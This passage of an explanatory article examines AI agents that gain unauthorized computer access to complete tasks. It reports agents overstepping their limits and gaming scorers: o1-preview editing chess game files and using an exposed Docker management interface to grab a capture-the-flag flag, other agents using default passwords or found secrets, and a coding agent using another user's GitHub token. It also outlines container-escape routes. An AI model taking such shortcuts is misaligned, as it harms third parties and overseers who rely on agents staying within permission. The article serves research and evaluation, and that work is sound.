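# Unauthorized computer access by AI agents as a shortcut to completing a task

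## What an agent can reach and what it may use

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that it uses over many steps to work on a task a person has set. Developers and outside testers have repeatedly recorded agents working on such tasks by using files, passwords and whole computer systems that nobody had allowed them to use. The first widely discussed cases date from 2024 and were confined to tests. By July 2026, agents had broken into the servers of a company that had no part in the test they were taking. The agents in these cases were working on an ordinary assignment or a security exercise, and unauthorized access was a quicker way, sometimes the only way, to get a result that would count as success.

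### An agent at work

Suppose a company's invoicing program gets some totals wrong. The program runs on a company server, and an engineer tells an agent to fix it so that its forty automatic tests pass. The model inside the agent can only produce text. The harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits, acts on that text. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next command. Between commands, the model often writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, treats the harness and model as one unit to be measured, because every test of an agent tests the two working together.

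The engineer does not want a stray command to damage the rest of the server, so the harness runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems. One definition in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an environment that lets software reach only the resources it is authorized to use. A sandbox that met this definition would prevent unauthorized access by the agent, but real sandboxes have gaps that can let an agent reach more than it may use.

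Many of them consist of containers, which are packaged, partly isolated environments for running programs on a shared machine. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that each program gets its own view of the operating system and can see and affect only itself. But all the containers on a machine share the same kernel, the core of the host's operating system, and the bulletin lists "escape" from a container among the threats the host must guard against. Separate software starts the containers and gives each its share of memory and disk, and anyone who can send commands to that software can control all of them.

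Systems outside the container usually require a credential, which is a password, token or key that they accept as proof of who may use them. The NIST glossary entry for *credential* includes some definitions that describe evidence of a person's right or authority, and others that describe data tying an identity to something its holder possesses. A server can check only the data, so it will open the payroll database to any program that presents the payroll manager's password, whether or not the manager knows about it.

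Finally, a scorer (Anthropic's word is "grader") decides whether an attempt counts as a success. The scorer is a program or a second model, and in the invoicing example it is the set of forty tests. Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that claim is in the transcript, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the outcome protects against false claims of success, but a scorer that checks nothing else does not check how the agent produced it, so forty passed tests count as a success whether the agent corrected the addition or rewrote the tests.

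### Access and permission

Technical access is what a system lets the agent do, while permission is what the person entitled to decide has allowed it to do, expressly or by implication. In older software the two are closely matched, because an administrator assigns each account a role and the system refuses anything outside that role. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that agents instead get most of their authority from instructions in ordinary language, which are ambiguous and depend on context.

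The engineer's one sentence has to serve the same purpose as the administrator's whole list. It clearly covers reading and editing the invoicing code, though it mentions neither. It does not cover the payroll folder on the same server, and the engineer could not authorize access to that folder because payroll belongs to another department. It is less clear whether the sentence covers restarting a database that several other programs share, and a careful human contractor would probably ask first.

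Access and permission can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations:

| | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can | It edits the invoicing code, as the engineer asked. | It opens the payroll folder, which an administrator forgot to lock. |
| The agent cannot | The engineer told it to consult a design document, but the document server rejects the connection. | The customer database lies behind a firewall, and the agent has neither a password nor any business there. |

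Out-of-scope access, the upper right-hand cell of the table, is the use of a file, system or credential that the agent can reach but has no permission to use for its task. An agent can move between cells during a job. If it comes across a working password for the customer database, or finds a flaw in the firewall, it gains technical access but no new permission, and so moves from the bottom right of the table to the top right.

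An agent also does not gain permission to take an action or use data just because doing so would help with its task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. Eleven of the agent's actions served the day's stated goals, and 7 went beyond them. The study distinguishes action overreach, such as telephoning the airport when nobody had asked for a call, from data overreach, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The bank records would improve the budget, but the user had not offered them.

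Zhang and colleagues made this distinction measurable with 286 test tasks. Each task has an "authorization contract" containing the instruction, a set of completion criteria, and a set of actions that fall outside the authorization. A run counts as complete if it meets at least one of the criteria, and as out of authorization if it includes at least one of the listed actions. The two are judged independently, so a run can be both. The researchers deliberately left the listed actions possible in the sandbox, on the principle that being able to delete files does not give an agent permission to delete them. They also kept an authorized way to finish the task available.

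Zhang and colleagues found an out-of-authorization action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. This suggests that agents often go beyond what they are permitted to do when the system does not stop them. The figure is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday work, because the researchers built the tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping, and each task puts some pressure on the agent.

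In any measurement of this kind, if the testers write the limits into the prompt, the agent only has to check its actions against the text, and the test no longer shows whether it can work out the limits itself, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes. If they leave the limits unwritten, some of the verdicts will depend on what the testers consider obvious.

Even in security exercises, where breaking in is the assignment, an agent may attack only the target system. In a capture-the-flag test, that is the system holding the secret text, or flag, that the agent has to retrieve. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that each of the institute's tasks has a defined scope and rules, and that its testers count an action as cheating if it leaves the scope or breaks a rule. The same attack can therefore be the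 intended solution on one machine and out-of-scope access on another, so a record of the technique alone is not enough to tell which it was.

### The shortcut

The shortcuts in these cases are examples of reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designer did not intend. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a scorer rewards each attempt according to its result, without judging the steps taken. The training procedure then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely in future. Suppose twelve out of a hundred attempts at the invoicing task pass, ten because the agent repaired the program and two because it rewrote the tests. The procedure strengthens the steps of all twelve. If the program is too hard for the agent to repair, only the attempts that rewrote the tests pass, so the procedure strengthens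 only those. OpenAI describes a real case in its August 2026 technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent in training had to recreate a hidden piece of software, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward.

Most reward hacking involves no unauthorized access. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the center's own test records for reward hacking. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* sorts what they found into solution contamination, where the agent gets information that gives the answer away, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the scoring. On one set of security tasks, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success that came from crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. That is grader gaming, but the agent had been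 told to attack that server. In other tasks, agents found walkthroughs on public web pages. Copying a public walkthrough spoils the test but involves no unauthorized access.

OpenAI reports that in its own training runs, the vast majority of cheating usually consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. AISI reports that every model in its analysis attempted to cheat some of the time, but it counts searching the web for a solution as cheating, as well as attacking a system that was not the target. The rate of out-of-scope access will therefore normally be lower than the reported rate of cheating.

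A single attempt can combine public information with unauthorized access. If an agent has no internet connection and breaks through a network control to read a public walkthrough, breaching the control is the out-of-scope access, regardless of what the agent goes on to fetch.

An unintended route can still be welcome. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, failing the test as written but getting a better result for the customer. OpenAI acknowledges that people often want an agent to find hidden efficiencies, which makes the line hard to draw in training. Whether the agent had permission is a clearer test than whether the designer intended the route. The engineer may be delighted by a repair that nobody had thought of, but will object if the agent went through the payroll folder without permission to make it.

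Unauthorized access can also occur without a shortcut. Most countries make it a crime to knowingly enter a computer system without authorization, and a criminal can order an agent to do so. The agent then does exactly what its user intended, and the assignment itself is wrong. The cases of interest here are those in which an agent takes a shortcut to its goal by using a file, interface, credential or system outside the task.

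### Four routes

These paths differ in how much an agent has to overcome. The easiest is to write to files that someone left open. The invoicing tests may be in the same folder as the code, and the agent needs to write in that folder to do its job, so no access control stops it from altering the tests too, even if it has permission to change only the code. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts a similar case, a chess experiment by the research group Palisade Research in which reasoning models in a losing position often edited the game's files.

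*BOD 23-02*, a 2023 directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a management interface for network equipment as one that only authorized users should use, for administrative work. Most of these interfaces belong on a separate management network, but a configuration mistake can expose them to anyone. The software that starts and stops containers has a similar interface. OpenAI's o1-preview used one after the container for its capture-the-flag test failed to start, according to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025). When such an interface requires no password, only its evident purpose shows that it is reserved for administrators.

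On the third route, the system requires a credential and the agent uses someone else's. While looking for the fault in the invoicing program, it may open a configuration file that contains the database administrator's password. Reading the file was arguably part of the job, but logging in as the administrator was not, even though the database accepts the password from anyone who enters it. An agent also lacks permission to log in with a password that its owner published by mistake, because publishing it by mistake doesn't authorize anyone to use it.

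The remaining route is breaking a barrier, where the agent exploits a flaw in the software that blocks its access. Because the agent has no technical access until it exploits the flaw, its behavior is harder to explain as an innocent mistake than on the other routes. A mistake is still possible, since a deliberate block and a broken network connection can look alike from inside a sandbox.

This order is a poor guide to harm. Overwriting an unprotected file that a hundred companies depend on could do far more damage than escaping from a container on an isolated test machine. An agent can also combine routes. A password found in an open file may give it access to a management interface, which may let it get past a barrier.

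There is little evidence on whether agents take some routes more readily than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which the security company Gray Swan put a model called Beam in situations that offered both an honest way and a forbidden one. Beam took a shortcut that harmed third parties in 1 of 5 episodes where the software had a flaw in its authorization checks, in 3 of 5 where an administrator's credential was weak, and in 3 of 5 where overwriting a shared store of software packages was the only way to get the task moving again. Five episodes per situation are too few to rank the routes, and the lack of any other way forward in the last situation may matter more than the route.

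## Editing a chess game's files to win

In the simplest of these cases, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research told agents to beat a chess program stronger than any human player, and gave them a command line on the machine where the game was running. Some of the agents edited the game's files to give themselves a winning position, without using anyone's password or getting past any barrier. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, published in February 2025, describes the experiment.

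Newer models have long since replaced the ones in the study, so its percentages from early 2025 are weak evidence of how often a current agent would do the same. The argument about what the experiment showed is still relevant. It concerns how an agent should read an instruction that neither allows nor forbids what it is about to do, a problem that comes up in most cases of out-of-scope access.

### The set-up

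The opponent was Stockfish, a free chess engine. The agents played Black, so they moved second (Fortune, 2025). Each agent had a Unix shell, a command line for running programs and for listing, reading and changing files. It was supposed to submit its moves through a small script. The researchers told each agent that its task was "to win against a powerful chess engine" by running that script, and added, "Take a look around, start a game, play as Black".

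The harness took the agent through a repeating cycle of four phases. The agent reviewed the latest output and stored useful facts in memory, revised its plan with a reminder to consider alternative approaches, chose an immediate goal, and issued a command. Its standing instructions were to try straightforward approaches first and to change methods based on the results.

Further constraints prohibited resource-intensive commands, long-running operations, commands that needed user input, and anything that might seriously harm the host system. These rules protected the machine and kept the experiment running, but none of them concerned the game. The researchers did not tell the agent to follow the rules of chess, to leave the game's files alone, or to change the board only through the script. The harness also had no command for asking the person who had set the task a question, so an agent that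 was unsure what it was allowed to do had to decide for itself.

Between January 10 and February 13, 2025, the researchers ran hundreds of games with each of seven models, according to TIME, which reported the results ahead of publication. They used a language model to judge which runs counted as hacking, and people also inspected the transcripts. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, object to both methods because people can't read transcripts in large numbers and a judging model can be unreliable. The figures also depend on what the judge was asked to look for, and the chess study counted several rather different things as "hacking".

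### What the models did

Chess software can store a position as a line of text in a notation called FEN, which records where each piece stands and whose turn it is. The game in the experiment kept this line in a file that the agent could change.

In the run that TIME recounts, OpenAI's o1-preview was losing when it wrote, "I need to completely pivot my approach". It then wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It edited the game file to give itself a dominant position, and Stockfish resigned.

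The model had distinguished winning from winning fairly before it edited the file, so ignorance of the rules of chess can't explain this. But the reasoning quoted from that run treats the wording of the task as the whole instruction, and includes nothing about whether the person who set the task would object or whether the agent had the right to change the file.

Some agents tried to replace their opponent. Others ran their own copy of Stockfish and used it to choose their moves. Palisade had expected agents to rewrite the board if they had the opportunity and no other way to win, but had not predicted these two methods.

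These methods raise quite different questions of access. An agent that rewrites the position or replaces the opponent changes files that the game depends on, which it doesn't need to do in order to play. An agent that consults its own copy of the engine leaves the game's files unchanged. Consulting an engine breaks the rules of chess, but it is a doubtful example of out-of-scope access, since the agent had a general-purpose command line and no list of forbidden programs. A single rate of "hacking" therefore mixes breaches of the rules of chess with the use of files outside the task.

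### How often, and with which models

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish* describes a preliminary trial by Palisade in which o1-preview manipulated the files in all five runs. The rate was lower in Palisade's published February 2025 study, where the same model tried to cheat in 37% of runs and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% of runs and never succeeded. The other five models, o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, never tried without a hint from the researchers.

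Ladish called these figures approximate, since developers change their models without telling anyone and a repeat of the same test might give different results. The rate for o1-preview dropped after the early trials, so the researchers left those trials out of the final figures. Volkov, who led the study, told TIME that OpenAI might have tightened the model's guardrails in the meantime. He thought R1's success rate was probably too low, because heavy demand had made DeepSeek's service unstable and R1 had less time to think than o1-preview.

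A later version of the study added newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It lists o3 and R1 as models that often hack by default. o3 hacked more often than o1-preview had, while o1, GPT-4o and both Claude models never hacked under the default prompt.

Hacking did not consistently increase with capability across the three OpenAI models. o1 was more powerful than o1-preview but did not hack at all, while o3 hacked more than either. Something in how OpenAI trained or restricted each model presumably explains part of the difference, but outsiders can't tell what. One of Palisade's researchers has taken the absence of hacking by the Claude models as evidence that developers have some control over this behavior.

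GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did hack when the researchers told them that normal play would not work. This is close to a plain fact for a language model facing Stockfish. It isn't an instruction to cheat, but it does hint that the user expects the agent to try something else. The older models may not have realized they were going to lose, or they may have realized it but seen no sign, before the hint, that the user would welcome another method.

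The researchers also removed words from the prompt. One variation dropped the invitation to look around, and another, labeled "powerless", evidently dropped the word "powerful". o3 still hacked under both. Palisade had at first suspected, The Decoder reports, that calling the opponent "powerful" was enough to make o1-preview manipulate files. Roth and colleagues later tested a similar idea with five newer models in three two-player games other than chess. They described the opponent as very weak, very capable or cutting-edge, and for most models this changed the hacking rate by less than one standard error. A single adjective therefore looks like a poor general explanation, though these results don't establish why o1-preview hacked in 2024.

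### Whether the edits were cheating

Critics of the study accept that the models edited the files, but one of them, in an online discussion that Palisade's researchers joined, objected to the words "hacking" and "cheating". The critic argued that hacking a chess game ordinarily means entering a system one wasn't meant to enter, defeating a security measure, and gaining a forbidden advantage. Altering a game on a tournament server would meet all three conditions. Palisade's experiment had no security measure to defeat. The researchers had given the agent access to the files and invited it to look around, and they hadn't mentioned a tournament or said they were measuring its strength at chess.

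On this view, editing a game file is cheating only in some circumstances. A programmer testing whether Stockfish resigns correctly might set up a lost position by hand, and nobody would mind. The critic also imagined a person locked in a room who can get out only by defeating a chess engine that controls the door. If that person escaped by editing the game file, it would be unfair to announce publicly that they cheat. An agent that knows it can't beat Stockfish, has been told to win and finds that it can edit the game files might also conclude that it is facing a test of lateral thinking. No model in the study could have won by ordinary play, so any model that won would be counted as a hacker.

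One of Palisade's researchers replied that the experiment was somewhat ambiguous but still much closer to cheating. He argued that chess has well-defined rules, which the models know, and that situations where a person may rewrite the board are uncommon compared with ordinary games. He also pointed out that most models given the same prompt left the files alone, which would be odd if the prompt invited them to edit the board. Others in the discussion noted that the task mentioned only one file, the script for submitting moves, and that people do run models against chess engines to measure how well the models play. Those results would be worthless if the agent had edited the board.

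The critic answered that the rules of chess are always the same, so an agent can't use them to tell whether it is in a game of chess or in a puzzle that involves chess. That seems right, but an agent that can't tell still has to act, and it makes sense for it to consider how often people who mention a game of chess are asking for one. The comparison between models is weaker support for Palisade than it first appears. A model might leave the files alone because it understood the request as one for a fair game, because it didn't come up with the edit, or because its developer had trained it not to do such things. Palisade's own researcher raised much the same possibilities, and suggested asking the models what they took the rules to be and repeating the test with an instruction not to cheat.

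The critic also argued that a bad result from vague instructions doesn't always reveal a problem with whoever followed them. Suppose a householder waves at some fallen branches and asks the gardeners to clear up the mess. Pulling down a clean white gazebo as well would reveal something worrying about the gardeners, but clearing away an unlabeled sculpture made of branches, right next to the pile, would only show that the householder should give better instructions. The chess prompt falls somewhere between these cases. It gave the agent no purpose beyond winning, and an outsider could think of respectable reasons either to want a fair game or not to care. But people give coding agents similarly careless prompts, such as telling them to get some failing tests to pass and not to stop until they do. It is therefore useful to know how an agent acts when a prompt leaves something out, even if the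 person who wrote it is partly to blame.

If readers take "hacking" to mean a break-in, this is a good objection to the word, but it does not show that the behavior is harmless.

### What follows about access

The agent was able to change the position file, but whether it had permission to is disputed. No access control blocked the edit, so the experiment is no evidence that an agent would bypass one. o1-preview came closer to that in the capture-the-flag test where it used an exposed management interface. The researchers also didn't forbid the edit, so the study can't show that a model would disregard an explicit limit. Whether a court would consider such an edit unauthorized access is a separate question.

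The experiment shows that some models, when they could not reach a goal in the expected way, used whatever the machine let them change. The reasoning from the o1-preview run suggests how this can happen without the model deciding to break a rule. It looked for a prohibition in the task's wording, found none, and went ahead. In the invoicing example, an agent that reasoned the same way would conclude that it could rewrite the tests, since the engineer never said it couldn't.

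Palisade chose an opponent that the models couldn't beat and left the game's files where the models could edit them, expecting that some of them would. The 37% is therefore not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work. Palisade's researchers describe the result as an existence proof, and it is sound evidence that the behavior can occur.

### Later experiments

The later tests most similar to Palisade's chess study used a different game or different conditions, so they are better evidence about the general pattern than about Palisade's figures.

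*Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) used tic-tac-toe instead of chess, and gave the model a written description of a computer rather than access to a real one. In the game described, the opponent threatened to complete two lines at once. The model could block only one, so it would lose to correct play. It then stated a single action, which was not carried out. The list of available actions included editing files, so whether doing so was unauthorized is even less clear than in the chess study.

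The models' behavior depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With no system prompt, all three models (o1, o3-mini and R1) made a legal move every time. With a plain instruction to win, only o3-mini edited a file, in 6% of responses. When Malmqvist told the models that they always find a creative way to win, even when it looks hopeless, the share of edits rose to 63% for o1, 80% for o3-mini and 81% for R1. Most of these edits changed the stored board, as o1-preview had done in chess. o1 and o3-mini had both left the files alone in Palisade's first study, but that did not guarantee they would do so under a different prompt. When a prompt told the models never to consider a losing move, they quit the game in more than half of the responses. Quitting might be a way of gaming the instruction, but the player was allowed to quit.

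Roth and colleagues ran twelve models as agents in 21 text games. They planted the shortcuts themselves so that software could detect each use without a judge. Every model played five sessions of each game, with three playthroughs per session. The study counted the sessions in which the agent used a planted shortcut at least once.

| Planted shortcut | Average over twelve models | Highest rate for one model |
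|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in the game's code | 34.8% | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Reading a hidden file with the solution | 12.7% | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Writing text into the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The most common shortcut was making an illegal move that the faulty program accepted, which involved no forbidden file. The rarest was reading or altering an opponent's instructions, the shortcut most like tampering with the opponent in the chess experiment. Seven of the twelve models never did this, including o3, which had hacked readily at chess. However, o3 opened the hidden solution in 29.1% of the relevant sessions. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict what it will do in another, which is a good reason not to apply the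 chess percentages to other tasks.

Roth and colleagues' default prompts leave open the same question as Palisade's did, because they tell the agent to follow the rules of the game but not which files it may read. The software would also flag an agent that opened the solution file out of curiosity. But Roth and colleagues also tried the instruction that Palisade's researcher had suggested. With five models and three single-player games, they compared prompts that gave only the rules, prompts that told the agent to follow them strictly, and prompts that expressly forbade hacking and unintended behavior. Hacking became less frequent at each step but did not disappear even under the express ban, so ambiguity explains only part of the behavior in these games. For most models and games, agents also took the shortcut more often when the puzzle was harder.

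The remaining objection is that Palisade's agents had no honest way to win. *CheatBench*, a set of tests from September 2026, avoids this problem by starting the agent from a favorable position. It includes thirty hard chess puzzles against Stockfish, in which the agent plays White and repeated engine searches indicate that White is winning. The agent has an hour and may reset the game six times. It can read files and send requests to other software, but it has no shell, so it can't take over the machine the way o1-preview could. Looking through the files does not count against it. An agent that tampers with one of these games can't be excused on the grounds that it had no other way to win, as o1-preview might have been.

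## Using an exposed management interface in a capture-the-flag test

A few months before Palisade's chess games, o1-preview went well beyond editing an open file when it used an exposed management interface to get the flag in a capture-the-flag test. The test's target had failed to start, and a configuration mistake had left the interface open. OpenAI (2024) described the case in its system card for the o1 models, a report on their abilities and risks dated September 12, 2024.

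### What the agent did

OpenAI was testing its models on more than a hundred challenges from high-school, college and professional hacking contests. The agent had standard security-testing tools and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. The model in this attempt was a research version of o1-preview without the additional safety training that OpenAI gave the released version.

The target was a container that the agent was supposed to reach over a network. The intended solution was to find a flaw in the software running there and exploit it, but a bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure kept the container from starting. When the agent couldn't connect, it suspected a fault in the system that translates machine names into network addresses, and it scanned the network. The scan did not find the target. It did find the management interface of Docker, a widely used program for running containers,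 on the virtual machine that hosted the test. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a physical one.)

The agent used this interface to list the containers on the host, identified the broken target and briefly tried to work out why it had not started. When it could not repair the target, it started a new copy of the container, set to print the flag at startup, and read the flag in the copy's log.

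The agent got the flag without finding the flaw in the software, or even looking at the software, so the flag did not measure its hacking skill.

### Why control of the interface is control of the host

According to Docker's documentation, the program behind this interface normally runs with full administrator rights on the host. Anyone who can send it commands can create a container that includes the host's entire file system and can change it without restriction, so the usual isolation between containers and the host offers no protection. Docker tells administrators to let only trusted users control the program. It also warns that a firewall may block other machines from the interface but still leave it open to containers, where an agent would normally be working.

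OpenAI says its test infrastructure remained secure because its security did not depend on the isolation between containers and host, or on the boundary of the virtual machine. It does not name the boundary it did rely on. If OpenAI's account is right, the agent could have taken over the whole virtual machine without endangering anything else. That limit on the possible damage is reassuring, but it is due to the people who designed the infrastructure, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent knew the host was expendable.

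### OpenAI's two readings

OpenAI calls the behavior "benign and within the range of systems administration and troubleshooting tasks" that it expects models to perform, but also says the example reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same few things, such as resources and access, because these help with almost any goal. On this reading, the agent gained access to the host when its goal was blocked, then used that access to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

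Most of the steps fit the reading that the agent was troubleshooting. An engineer whose server did not respond would also check the address, see what was on the network and try to find out why the container was down. If the agent had managed to repair the container, it would still have had to find the flaw. Starting the altered copy does not fit this reading, because it left the original container broken and let the agent skip the exercise. Even the earlier steps are normal only for someone who looks after the host, and OpenAI does not claim to have given the agent that job.

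The power-seeking reading describes the sequence of events correctly, but the amount of power the agent gained is poor evidence of what it wanted. Access to the interface can't be limited to part of the host, so an agent that wanted only to restart one container would have gained the same control as one that wanted to take over everything. How the agent used that control is better evidence, and every use that OpenAI lists concerned this one challenge. OpenAI mentions no attempt to read the flags of other challenges, keep the access for later or hide what had happened. The agent also came across the interface while looking for its target.

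So the case is weak evidence that o1-preview had a general tendency to accumulate power, and a single attempt could not have established one anyway. It is better evidence for a narrower worry, that an agent might take control of a host to finish its task even if it does not want power in general.

### What it was allowed to attack

Neither reading settles whether the agent had permission. It was assigned to attack the software in one container. OpenAI owned both the host and the target, but permission to attack one of an owner's machines does not extend to the others. Similarly, the engineer in the invoicing example worked for the company that owned the payroll folder, but that did not authorize the engineer to access it.

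We can judge each step by imagining that the agent had asked OpenAI first. OpenAI might well have agreed to the network scan, since a contestant has to locate the target, and perhaps to a look at why the container was down. It would be very unlikely to have agreed to a copy of the container that printed the flag, because that defeated the purpose of the test. Starting the copy was out-of-scope access, and using the interface at all probably was too. Calling the behavior benign afterwards is a judgment about harm and doesn't mean the agent had permission. OpenAI's account leaves out the agent's instructions, so an outsider can't tell whether they explicitly put the host off limits.

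OpenAI reports in the same system card that most of the solutions found by o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini were shortcuts that the contest organizers had not foreseen. For example, a model used a simple programming technique to solve a challenge that was supposed to require an advanced one. That was as unexpected as the use of the management interface, but it raises no question of permission, since the model was solving the challenge it had been given.

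### What would happen to a human contestant

The rules of human hacking contests generally put the organizers' own machines off limits. Under picoCTF's *Competition Rules*, which Carnegie Mellon University wrote for a 2025 contest aimed at school students, attacking "machines not explicitly designated as targets is cheating", and the university may disqualify a team for it, though the same rules encourage contestants to solve problems in novel and creative ways. An agent that used an open management interface would still break the rules of the President's Cup, a US government contest, because CISA forbids contestants to tamper with the hosting environment or target it at all. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a contest for students, also puts its infrastructure out of scope and tells contestants who are unsure about a component to ask before attacking it.

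The rules of EverSec CTF are more lenient about solutions that the organizers did not intend. Contestants may use them but must report them afterwards. It is doubtful whether this permission covers taking over the host.

The thanks also have a human precedent. *Capturing all the flags in BSidesSF CTF by pwning our infrastructure* (Eastes, 2017) describes a contest with more than 500 teams that Eastes helped to run. While solving one of the early challenges, a contestant found an access token that the hosting software had automatically placed in the container. The token gave him control of all the machines running the contest, and therefore access to most of the other flags. He confirmed that he had control, told the organizers and left the flags alone. Eastes credited him publicly, fixed the fault and blamed his own team for not reading the documentation closely enough.

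Some organizers pay for such discoveries. Under the terms in Google's *kCTF VRP Setup*, people can earn a reward for breaking the company's contest infrastructure, provided they do it on a demonstration system Google has set up for that purpose, so they have permission before they start.

A human contestant who did what o1-preview did would therefore probably lose the points for that flag, and in a strict contest would be disqualified. They might also be thanked for pointing out the open interface. The outcome would depend heavily on whether they reported the fault or quietly used it to score.

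The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because human contestants have accepted written rules and can contact the organizers when a challenge is broken, while an agent in an automated test often has nobody to ask. It can still stop and report that the target is not running, which would have been the correct answer here. OpenAI does not mention any such report, but its staff could see what the agent had done, so they still learned of the fault.

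### Later cases

In its December system card for the finished o1, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had not observed the reward hacking on cybersecurity tasks that it had seen with o1-preview. Similarly, o1 never tried to hack without a hint in Palisade's first chess study. The absence of further cases in OpenAI's tests could be due to its changes in testing methods, or to the safety training that this o1 had received and the o1-preview in the September case had not. OpenAI may also have closed the interface or fixed the container, which could also explain the result.

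*Oh My Rogue Agent*, a blog post by a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes a 2026 case that is closer to the original. The researcher wrote it just after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. In one of the company's capture-the-flag tests, an agent running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro got stuck and began looking for its target's source code. It searched its container's file system, found a secret file, and worked out which service the secret belonged to. It then got into that service's local interface with the default password, found the container running its challenge, and took the flag directly from it.

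As with o1-preview, the agent got around the challenge through the software that supported it, but the cases differ in two important ways. First, ProjectDiscovery gives no indication that the target was broken, so the agent seems to have been merely stuck, and an agent evidently doesn't need an impossible task to behave like this. Second, the interface required a password, which makes it harder to regard as open to anyone. However, the company had put the secret file in the container to give the agent certain settings, and an agent might assume it was meant to use a secret it found in its own working area. That would better explain why the agent read the file than why it guessed that nobody had changed a password.

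An agent running Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, also looked for source code, which did not exist in this test. It found an internal network address in its settings and followed it to the service where ProjectDiscovery was recording every challenge in the run. There it found a flag and the solutions to all the other challenges. According to the post, the agent doubted that the flag was the right one and kept trying to solve the challenge properly for a while, but eventually submitted the flag.

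In another test, the agent was supposed to break into its target and use it to reach other machines on the target's internal network. In three separate runs, it followed a machine name into a different challenge, broke into that one and submitted its flag. This looks like an honest mistake. ProjectDiscovery noticed the problem only because the assigned challenge kept coming up as unsolved, so the agent gained nothing by submitting the wrong flag. The assignment also involved moving from machine to machine, and because ProjectDiscovery had not fully separated the challenges, a machine from another challenge looked like the next step. The agent was still out of scope, and on a network that included other people's systems, the same mistake could have harmed one of them.

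ProjectDiscovery is building a commercial AI security product, and the post compares the company's precautions favorably with OpenAI's. It describes the runs without publishing their records, so outsiders can't check them. But several of the stories depend on the company's own configuration mistakes, which it had little reason to invent. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from outside the industry. It reports that models found four unintended ways out while the researchers were building a test of container escape.

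ProjectDiscovery adds that roughly 20% of the solutions in its internal tests used an unintended path, meaning they solved the challenge through a different flaw from the one it was designed around. Most contests allow this if the flaw is in the right target, so the 20% figure is not a rate of out-of-scope access.

The company traced most of this behavior to the search for source code. It now tells agents at the start that they are testing the target from outside and do not have access to its source code. It says the behavior has since become rare, though it gives no figures. The added sentence gives agents a reason not to search but doesn't forbid anything, so the improvement is no evidence that these agents would have obeyed a rule against entering the other systems.

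## Coding agents that use credentials and privileges they were not given

Coding agents do ordinary work on company machines, where passwords and tokens give access to real people's accounts. An agent that takes a shortcut there can act in a colleague's name or destroy a customer's data, which the agents in the capture-the-flag tests mostly could not do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described such cases from their own offices in 2026, and a small software company has described one in which it lost its main database.

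### How an agent comes to hold too much access

An operating system bases a program's permissions largely on the account that started it. If the engineer in the invoicing example starts the agent from their own command line, the agent can read every file the engineer can read and use any service the engineer's machine is already logged in to. The agent therefore has all the access the engineer needs for their whole job, even though it is doing only one task.

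Such a machine usually has credentials on it. Programs need to log in to databases and other services without a person typing a password each time, so developers put tokens in configuration files or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A coding agent reads configuration files as a normal part of its work, so it will come across tokens meant for other programs, and sometimes a token that a colleague left in a shared folder and forgot.

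A token rarely comes with a description of what its owner intended it for, and it can grant much more access than that purpose requires.

This problem may get worse as agents become more capable. Anthropic says in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that people give more capable models more autonomy and more powerful tools, and have a natural incentive to watch them less closely.

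### From an obstacle to someone else's token

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes one of the clearest cases. A user inside the company asked the agent to make a pull request (a proposal to change a shared body of code) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent could not do this because it was not logged in. Rather than ask the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a personal access token that someone had misplaced there, and used it, even though it knew the token belonged to a different user.

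A developer might do most of this sequence too, since people who can't log in often look for a stored login. The agent went wrong in the last step, when it treated having a valid token as permission to use it. GitHub also attributes actions taken with a token to the token's owner, so its records would name someone who had nothing to do with the change.

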